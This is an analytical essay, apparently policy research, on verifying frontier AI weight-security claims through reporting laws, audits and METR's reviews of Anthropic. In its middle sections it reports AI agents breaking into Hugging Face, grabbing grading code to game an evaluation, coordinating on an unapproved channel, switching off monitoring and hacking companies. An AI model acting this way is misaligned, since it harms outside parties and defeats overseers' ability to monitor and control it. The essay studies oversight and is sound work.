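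The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same condition about death or injury, and both take effect in January 2027. New York's original version was broader. An incident could include the compromise or release of weights if there was evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. A March 2026 amendment replaced that definition and brought the act closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

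The EU's Code of Practice lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among serious cybersecurity breaches, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The phrase covers copying by an outsider as well as by the model itself. A developer that has signed the code must report such a breach within five days, even if it only suspects one with reasonable likelihood. The code's drafters clearly meant to include theft, but a company's lawyers might still find an argument against reporting it, because the code gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, property, the environment or basic rights.

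US securities rules are about investors rather than safety. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. According to webhosting.today (2026), the company has four business days to disclose the incident after deciding that it is material. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision, but the US attorney general can postpone disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety, and a foreign state's theft of weights might well qualify.

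These rules apply to Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, but not to OpenAI, which is private. They will apply to Anthropic once its registration to sell shares takes effect. The theft of its best model would almost certainly be material to Anthropic, but a company with as many other businesses as Google could more easily argue that such a theft was not material.

| Rules | Does theft of weights count by itself? | Deadline | Who gets the report | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
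|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, only if it causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, same condition | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
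| Illinois, SB 315 | No, same condition | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | State emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, on a natural reading | 5 days from awareness | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing by default |
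| US securities rules | If it is material to investors | 4 business days from that decision | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Depends on the case | The company's filing |

The three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. Readers of a yearly summary might guess which developer had an incident, because there are so few large ones, but officials must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, so the EU's fines apply to breaches of the AI Act itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date enforcement would begin.

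#### Anthropic's broader definition

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed national rules under which any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights would be a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. Developers would have to report it to a government agency within 15 days of having good reason to believe it had happened. Penalties would increase with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also wants developers to tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses their penetration tests have found and how far they have got in fixing them.

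This definition is much better for checking a security claim, because a theft disproves the claim as soon as it happens. It is narrower than the state laws in one respect, since it covers taking the weights or maliciously changing them but not just accessing them. Anthropic would also exempt the reports from public records laws, so officials would learn of more thefts but the public might not.

### What silence can mean

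If a developer has published no report of a theft, it may not have had one, or it may have had one without noticing. It may also have noticed a theft that it didn't have to report, or reported one in confidence.

Suppose there are 100 thefts of weights from different developers, and the developers detect 40 of them within a year and can link two of those to someone's injury. Even if every developer obeys the law, California officials would receive two reports, compared with 40 under Anthropic's definition.

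Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that thieves took a particular developer's weights last year. If that developer has filed no report, the official should lower the estimate to 19.7% under California's definition and to 13% under Anthropic's. A member of the public who can't see the reports should stay at 20% in both cases. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the definition matters more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

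It is uncertain how many thefts developers would detect. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* report found that intruders in the break-ins the company investigated in 2024 went undetected for a median of 11 days. Copying out a one-terabyte file of weights at ten megabits a second takes about nine days, so many of these intruders would have had enough time if they had reached the weights quickly.

A theft of weights would probably take longer to detect than the median, which leaves out intrusions that nobody has found and includes those that criminals revealed by demanding a ransom. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced attackers last years before discovery, which is more relevant to theft by states.

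Mandiant also found that 57% of the victims first heard about the break-in from someone outside, such as the police, another company or the attackers. A developer whose weights were stolen might get no warning like this. A criminal might try to sell the weights or post them online, but a state that wanted to use the model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer would then depend on its own monitoring, or on an intelligence agency that found out and was willing to share what it knew.

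### OpenAI's 2023 intrusion

In July 2024, The New York Times revealed that a hacker had breached OpenAI in 2023 and gained access to staff discussions of the company's technology. Executives had told employees at a meeting some 15 months earlier, but decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

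Today's state laws would not have required OpenAI to report that breach, since the hacker didn't reach the weights and nobody was hurt. The securities rules don't apply to OpenAI because it is a private company. The EU's code might have applied, because its definition of exfiltration includes "associated assets of a model", but it isn't clear whether conversations about technology count. Even if they did, OpenAI would have reported the breach to officials in confidence.

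The public found out because people who knew about the breach told a newspaper. Such a leak is less likely when only a few security employees know about a breach than when the company has told all its staff. SB 53 legally protects some of those security employees if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general or a federal authority. It does not protect them if they tell a journalist.

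SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that knew of a theft might therefore face a penalty for publicly denying it, though it could avoid that risk by saying nothing.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The public learned much more, and much sooner, about the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced it on July 21, 2026 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because the victim was another company, OpenAI would have found it hard to keep the incident secret.

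Another part of the incident, more relevant to weight security, took place on July 19. Five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). There was no outside victim to report this, so the public depended on OpenAI to disclose it. Nobody has reported that the agents took any weights, but they used internal systems without permission, which is evidence against any claim that those systems were closed to them.

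METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers. An outside investigation can reveal the scale of an incident and a likely explanation, which a short report to a state office might leave out. California's form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model.

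In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An intruder or insider who could do the same might steal the weights without setting off an alarm. This limits every reporting duty, because a company can't report a theft it hasn't detected.

#### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and wants a court to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

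The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

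The court has not ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards.

If the figure is right, most of these incidents were probably too minor to require a report under SB 53, which covers only incidents involving injury, catastrophic harm or deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. Even the attack on Hugging Face may not have met that standard. It would better fit the EU code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach, since the code mentions cyberattacks. Reports under both SB 53 and the code are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

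The case supports a criticism in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group argued that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", so that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Bonta had a very public incident to start from and the power to issue subpoenas, and still says that OpenAI withheld the details. An official who suspected a quiet theft of weights would have less to go on. (Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.)

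#### What one company's disclosure did for another

OpenAI's announcement also prompted the search in which Anthropic found break-ins by its own models. The search began on July 23, two days after the announcement, and by the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to a state office, Anthropic might have gone on missing these incidents. Similarly, a developer that learned how a thief had reached another company's weights could check its own systems for signs of the same attack. It would need a general description of the attack, not instructions for repeating it. Officials could pass on such a warning without naming the victim. This would help other developers, but the public still wouldn't know whose claim had failed.

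### Do reporting duties discourage companies from looking?

All these duties depend on what a company knows, so a company can have fewer breaches to report by looking less hard for them. It might keep fewer logs, stop an investigation early, or avoid checking whether an intruder who reached one server also reached the weights. A developer with excellent monitoring could then appear less secure than a careless competitor, because it would have more to report.

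Experience with data-breach laws gives this worry some support, although the evidence is more about companies hiding breaches or failing to record them than about failing to look for them. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often take charge of an investigation to keep its findings confidential in later lawsuits, and that some tell the investigators not to write a report. This can leave even the breached company without a clear record of what went wrong. The companies' main fear was being sued, so having to report confidentially to an official would probably discourage record-keeping less.

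Amir, Levi and Livne studied American listed companies in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when others discovered an attack that the company had withheld, compared with about 0.7% for attacks that companies disclosed themselves. The most likely explanation is that companies tend to hide the worst attacks, though investors may also have punished the concealment. The study can't count attacks that never came to light. It also predates the four-day rule, which may have made companies more forthcoming.

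Regulators can penalise a company for failing to look for breaches. According to webhosting.today, the hotel company Marriott discovered a breach at Starwood two years after buying the chain. Britain's data regulator held that checking an acquired company's security was not a one-off task. British, French and American regulators have also penalised organisations for neglecting precautions that their own risk assessments or accepted standards called for.

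The AI laws do less of this. In California the 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so the developer has a reason to delay concluding that one occurred. In New York and Illinois the reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that there was an incident, so it can't gain time by refusing to reach that conclusion. The EU's code goes further and makes developers track possible incidents, including by reviewing press reports, research and incident databases. It also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

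Keeping reports confidential probably makes companies more willing to investigate and report, but it also means the public can't use those reports to check a security claim. A law could keep the details secret but still require that the public be told, after a delay, which developer lost weights and when. Even then, officials would need some evidence that a developer could detect a theft before they treated a lack of reports from it as reassuring. They could get that evidence by having testers copy a decoy file out of the developer's systems and recording whether the developer noticed.

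## What independent evidence exists today, and why is there so little?

Breach reports and access records are not public, so outsiders depend mostly on what developers publish about their own security and on the few people who have assessed it. The table gives examples for seven developers. A dash means the table has no example, though the company may well have one.

| Developer | Certificates and accreditations | What it has published about protecting weights | Outside testers named | An outside judgement |
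|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001, CSA STAR Level 2 | A report on its ASL-3 standard (2025) and sections of its 2026 Risk Reports | Cathedral, under a bug bounty | At or below RAND's level 3, according to press reports |
| OpenAI | FedRAMP Moderate for two government products | A list of controls for unreleased weights (2026) | Cathedral, by agreement | At or below level 3, according to the same reports |
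| Google DeepMind | FedRAMP High for Google's cloud | Goals stated as RAND levels | — | An essay called its claim to have reached SL2 credible |
| Meta | — | A promise to limit access to a few experts | — | SaferAI scored its containment measures at 10% |
| Microsoft | FedRAMP authorisation for GCC High | Specific measures for high-risk models | — | SaferAI: 49% |
| Amazon | FedRAMP High for Bedrock | Nearly three pages on its security infrastructure | — | SaferAI: 74% |
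| xAI | — | A claim that it can stop "a motivated non-state actor" | — | An essay called that claim very implausible |

Five of the seven judgements in the last column are based on the companies' public documents. SaferAI rates documents, so Amazon's 74% is not evidence that its measures work. The accreditations cover particular services, which may hold only some copies of the weights.

The judgements on Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to what an outsider would want, but the reviewers' reasoning isn't public. Anthropic also said that RAND had no access to its internal systems. No outside reviewer with that access appears to have published an opinion on whether the security of Anthropic's weights meets the company's own standard.

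### What Anthropic's Risk Reports add

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security in less than two of its 104 pages. It sorts attacks into six categories, from compromised staff devices to physical break-ins, and lists ten controls. One control rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the attacker has a valid password.

Anthropic explains what each control is for but gives no test results. For example, it says its limit on outgoing data makes theft of the weights "more time-consuming and detectable". Readers can't tell from this how long a theft would take or how likely anyone would be to notice it.

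The same report gives much better evidence on a different safeguard, an AI system that checks for harmful actions by Claude while Claude writes code for Anthropic's staff. In an early test, the system caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. It also caught all 37 examples supplied by the UK AI Security Institute and 98% of 46 from scholars working with Apollo Research, another group that tests models. Some of these examples were simple, so real attacks might be harder to catch. But readers can see what the testers tried and how often the safeguard worked. Anthropic could publish similar figures for weight security, such as how many times testers tried to copy out a decoy file and how often the defenders noticed.

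Anthropic is franker about the limits in its August report. According to ai.rud.is, it writes that no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that use novel attacks. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow, because as it vets customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate, theft becomes a comparatively attractive way to get a model without safeguards.

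In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its security and other processes. It thought the errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of ability, but that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Admissions like these are fairly credible because they make the company look worse. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic revealed a lot it did not have to, and that he came away moderately reassured, assuming it hadn't silently left out the worst. An outside reviewer could check that assumption. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's whole report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so.

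### Outsiders know more about how models behave

Outsiders need a developer's permission to test its claim that a model's weights are secure, because an uninvited attempt to steal them is a crime. By contrast, if a developer claims that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, anyone with an account can ask the model and publish the answer without the developer's agreement, and other people can repeat the test.

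Developers also give outsiders privileged access for studying models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, published in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. In ten runs, according to ai.rud.is, a model took action against real targets on the live internet. Mainly because of this result, Anthropic then raised its risk estimate for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". No outside finding about weight security is known to have changed a developer's published rating.

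Reviewers with access have also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached its early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material.

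An earlier review had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company checked the text. No outsider appears to have published a similar assessment of the caveats Anthropic withheld on six of its ten weight-security controls.

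Some of these reviews assess reports that discuss weight security, but they don't check the security itself. In March 2026, METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which has an appendix on protecting the weights. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. But Anthropic's report covers harm caused by the model's own actions and excludes threats in which intentional harm by people plays a central role. A reviewer could accept its whole argument without forming a view on whether a criminal group could steal the weights. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among its measures for blocking misaligned models.

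Outside access to Anthropic is growing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The first requirement it names for evaluators is expertise in assessing what models can do. People with that expertise may not know how to judge a data centre's defences, so weight security will benefit only if Anthropic also gives security specialists similar access.

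### Why weight security is harder to get evidence on

Secrecy explains only part of the shortage of evidence. Developers themselves may not have good evidence of how well their defences would withstand an attack, unless they have paid for realistic tests. A tester can ask a model a thousand questions in an afternoon and count the harmful answers, but weight security doesn't produce results so readily, and the lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that the weights are secure.

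Companies other than the developer hold some of the existing evidence. In February, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The cloud companies have the records of their own sites and staff, and chip makers know the most about flaws in their hardware. An assessor who wanted to examine every copy of the weights might therefore need permission from several companies, each with other customers to protect. Google also competes with Anthropic. By contrast, METR needs only Anthropic's permission to study how Claude behaves.

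Findings about weight security also go out of date sooner than findings about models. METR's latest review covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, and a reader in November can still use it because each model has a name and a version. A company's network has no version number, and engineers add servers and change permissions every week. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. This seems right for weight security, but it would cost far more than a single review, and few people can test whether defences would stop a state attacker.

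A developer also stands to lose more from a bad finding than it would gain from a favourable one. Another good result would add little to the certificates that customers already see. A written opinion that the developer had missed its own standard could help a regulator prove that the developer violated its framework, or help investors sue if the developer had told them it had met the standard. Developers therefore have a reason to commission tests privately and keep the results from anyone who might publish them.

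But companies can accept some of this risk. Anthropic let METR publish its disagreement about the research threshold, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. Financial auditors publish their opinions on listed companies because the law requires it. Until a similar requirement covers weight security, the first developer to publish a bad result would be at a disadvantage to competitors that published nothing.

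Customers could demand more evidence, but most have little reason to. A bank that uses Claude cares whether Anthropic might leak the bank's data or suffer an outage. If a foreign state quietly copied the weights, the bank's service would continue as before. The people whom a stolen model might harm mostly have no contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for defence and health, and require developers to carry insurance for AI risks. An insurer that had to pay for the damage from a theft would have good reason to ask for proof that the weights were secure.

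### Is thin evidence good enough?

Someone could reasonably argue that the lack of independent evidence doesn't matter much. The weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, so it has a strong incentive to guard them, and it knows its own systems better than any outside inspector. Nobody asks drug companies to prove publicly that their formulas are safe from theft. Intelligence agencies also watch foreign hackers and may know about attacks that the public doesn't. If both the developer and the government have good reasons to prevent theft, publishing more evidence might achieve little and could help an attacker.

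The argument from self-interest is strongest for cheap protection against ordinary criminals, because a company that neglected such protection would be risking its own money. It is weaker for expensive protection against states, because the developer bears only part of the harm from a theft.

In a hypothetical case, a theft would do $50 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. A security measure that costs $200 million a year would lower the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. It would save society as a whole an expected $1 billion a year, but only $100 million of that would go to the developer, who would lose money by adopting it. A self-interested developer will turn down some worthwhile measures whenever others bear much of the harm. The example with drug formulas is therefore misleading, because the theft of a formula mostly hurts its owner.

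The developer's share of the harm from a theft may also shrink over time. Once it replaces a model with a better one, the old weights are worth much less to it commercially, but they are just as useful to somebody who wants help with a biological weapon. And if a state steals the weights and keeps quiet, the developer may lose few customers, so its commercial interest is partly in avoiding thefts that become public rather than all thefts.

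In February, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A developer's self-interest has therefore not been enough to produce protection against every attacker the public might worry about. Anthropic may still be spending enough, since some of that protection may not be possible yet for anyone.

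It's harder to judge how much governments know. The NSA works closely with Anthropic and could well have seen attacks on AI developers that it can't discuss. Elected officials seem to know much less. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies, a group of lawmakers wrote to ask for details. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that it says Anthropic failed to answer fully, including which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether the three incidents were the only ones. California's attorney general makes a similar complaint about OpenAI.

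Even if an agency knows how secure a developer's weights are, nobody else can use that knowledge to hold the developer to its promise unless the agency shares it. Without it, customers can't compare the developer's security with a rival's, and legislators can't tell whether voluntary promises are working. The agency may have reasons to say nothing, such as protecting its sources or continuing to use the model. The public learned the details of government reviewers' doubts about Microsoft's GCC High from journalists.

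## Can an auditor keep the details secret and still tell the public something useful?

A detailed description of how a developer protects its model weights could help a thief, which is a serious reason for developers to publish so little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that giving outsiders even high-level information about a company's security architecture is risky. Security engineers have an old answer to this concern from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. By the same reasoning, a developer should assume that a capable state or a former employee already knows how its defences work.

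The two arguments mostly concern different details. Kerckhoffs's argument applies to the design of a defence. A thief who reads that Anthropic requires two people to approve access to the weights still has to find a second person to approve it. The developers' argument applies to passwords, unrepaired flaws and the names of administrators. A company can quickly replace a leaked password but may need months to repair a flaw.

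Alarm settings are harder to classify. Suppose an alarm goes off when an account sends out more than ten gigabytes in a day. A thief who knows this can steal a one-terabyte file in about 16 weeks by taking nine gigabytes a day. If the alarm goes off at one gigabyte, a thief taking 0.9 gigabytes a day needs about three years, so publishing the setting would do much less harm. A developer with strong defences can therefore usually disclose more about them safely, though a refusal to disclose isn't proof of weakness.

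Another reason for secrecy is that future AI models may learn from what is published. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in the monitoring of its models out of its public August Risk Report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. It also keeps some information secret because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. This secrecy protects the company from competitors more than from thieves, and an auditor of weight security could leave most of this information out of a public statement without making the statement less useful.

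### What an attestation letter could contain

The usual compromise is to let an auditor see the confidential details and publish only the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to a regulator, while everyone else gets a summarised or redacted version. The shortest version is an attestation letter, a signed statement that gives only the auditor's conclusion.

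Here is what two auditors might write about the same imaginary developer:

| Subject | Informative letter | Empty letter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard used | RAND's SL3 benchmark, with three measures replaced by alternatives that we judged equivalent | Industry best practice |
| Systems covered | Every environment that holds the weights of the two most capable models, except one cloud provider's sites | The company's AI platform |
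| Dates | Records from January 1 to June 30; site visits in May | The past year |
| Access refused | One cloud provider would not show us its staff permissions | (Nothing) |
| Tests done | We checked every access request by computer, and testers spent eight weeks trying to copy out a decoy file | A range of procedures |
| Confidence | Moderate: we would probably have found careless errors, but perhaps not deliberate deception | We are satisfied |
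| Exceptions | Two serious weaknesses, one repaired and retested, the other due for repair by September 30 | No unresolved material concerns |
| When it lapses | On December 31, or earlier if the weights move to a new provider or the company has a serious breach | (Nothing) |

The second auditor could have written the empty letter without lying, because words like "material" and "satisfied" are so vague. But a reader can't tell from it what the developer would have had to do to fail.

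Developers would probably most like to leave out the line about refused access, but without it, readers will tend to assume that the auditor looked everywhere. The line about exceptions could help a thief most, so the letter gives only the number and severity of weaknesses. If revealing even the existence of a weakness is too dangerous, the auditor could delay the letter until the developer has fixed the weakness.

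An auditor also needs the right to say whether the company removed anything that mattered. METR's pilot study of AI agents at four developers is a good model for this. METR wrote that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

Readers of even an informative letter have to trust the auditor's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell competent evaluators from friendly ones. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, is writing about the risk of losing control of AI. Much of the evidence on weight security is more useful to criminals than evidence about that risk, but the point about judging evaluators still applies. Readers can judge the auditor's work a little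 if the letter reports that testers spent eight weeks on a decoy file, but not if it reports only that the auditor was satisfied.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The line about confidence is the hardest to write, because "moderate" could mean almost anything. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). Each level describes how sure the auditor is of a conclusion, whether good or bad, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's security is terrible.

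Suppose a developer claims that no employee acting alone could copy out the weights of its best model. Applied to this claim, the levels might work out as follows:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of the model, some private documents, written statements from the company | The company has a rule against solo access, and the responsible staff describe it consistently |
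| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; internal security documents, records of computing use and past incidents, interviews across the company | The rule worked in the cases examined, and the records suggest no forgotten copies |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to the models, detailed logs, authority to examine any area of concern | The rule has kept working across the company, and the auditor pursued every doubt |
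| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of systems, chips and decision-making, designed to catch deception | The company is not hiding a copy, or an employee to whom the rule doesn't apply |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for leading developers in general. An audit at that level would do little to verify a claim about weight security, because much of the auditor's access is querying a model, and the model's answers don't show who can copy its weights. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-2 audit could catch mistakes but would be less likely to catch fraud.

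Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one part of a company can give a wrong picture of the whole. For example, an auditor who examined only a developer's public service could truthfully report good security even if the systems that store the weights were less secure. They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its chips and how it makes decisions.

Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and the requirements help explain why. AAL-3 needs logs and accounts of computing use with cryptographic proof of their origin, so that the auditor doesn't have to take the company's word for them. At AAL-4, an auditor who wanted to rule out a hidden copy would have to account for every chip that could hold or run it, including chips in other companies' data centres. Both levels also need many specialists, and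 the developer would have to show them some of its most sensitive information. They call for research to make these levels feasible at a reasonable cost, and for early trials at the leading companies.

Three of the paper's contributors work for METR and others belong to groups that assess AI companies, so they may benefit if audits become common. But they admit that nobody can yet carry out the two best kinds of audit.

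### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nearest working example is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, and METR commented on what the company had removed. To review the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised that report during the process, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and listed the differences between the two reviews.

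#### Power to disagree

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, but still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

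An auditor of weight security would need the same freedom. A developer might be right that a criminal group couldn't steal its weights, even if the evidence it offers, such as a list of controls and a clean certificate, doesn't establish this. If the auditor could write only "agree" or "disagree" in its letter, readers couldn't tell whether it disputed the claim or the evidence.

#### What the withheld examples changed

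In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) in Anthropic's August Risk Report. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

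This is the best example so far of what a confidential review can add. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for withholding the examples, but withholding them made its monitoring look better than it was. The reviewers corrected that impression without publishing anything that would help someone evade the monitoring. Readers now know that the monitoring is weaker than it looked, though not by how much.

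According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that exceeding two was plausible. METR used one of the private figures to calculate that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company was, and only someone who had seen both versions could point that out.

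#### Redactions in November

METR's most extensive work at Anthropic also had the heaviest redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. At 40 hours a week, that comes to about 1,100 hours, more than twice the time FedRAMP's reviewers spent on Microsoft's GCC High.

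METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the public its main conclusions, including the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

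Readers therefore have to trust much of the reasoning without seeing it, but they know how much has been withheld. Even this would be a large improvement for weight security, because the public would get a verdict from somebody who had seen the evidence. A developer would also find it harder to justify such heavy redactions for weight security, since a summary of who can access the weights would do little to help a competitor train a better model.

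#### Has any review covered the weights?

None of METR's published reviews appears to have assessed whether Anthropic's weights are secure against theft. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues comes closest, because they examined a section of Anthropic's report whose appendix briefly covers weight security. They worked only from the written report, so even if they considered that part, they couldn't have checked whether the controls worked.

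### Who the auditors are

METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models, which Bot Mutiny reports it used mostly to analyse data. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges says that free use of the models is worth a lot of money and that some of METR's recent funding came through a programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It had about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

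The conflicts of interest are real, but METR has published several findings that Anthropic must have disliked. This is decent evidence that its ties to Anthropic haven't silenced it, although outsiders can't know what an auditor with weaker ties would have written. The objection about access seems more serious, because an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report, even if its staff are honest.

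Large accounting or security firms would have fewer social ties to developers but would normally charge them fees. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. A developer couldn't then dismiss an auditor for being strict, but somebody would still have to make the developers contribute.

Auditors can also be hacked, and an auditor that has found two serious weaknesses in a developer's defences is an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

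Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use:

- rooms on the company's premises where auditors read documents without taking copies
- temporary accounts that expire automatically
- access limited to what each auditor needs
- records of which files each auditor opened

The reading room is probably the most useful of these for weight security, because the auditor's office then has no plan of the defences that someone could steal.

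### Audit duties and evaluators inside companies

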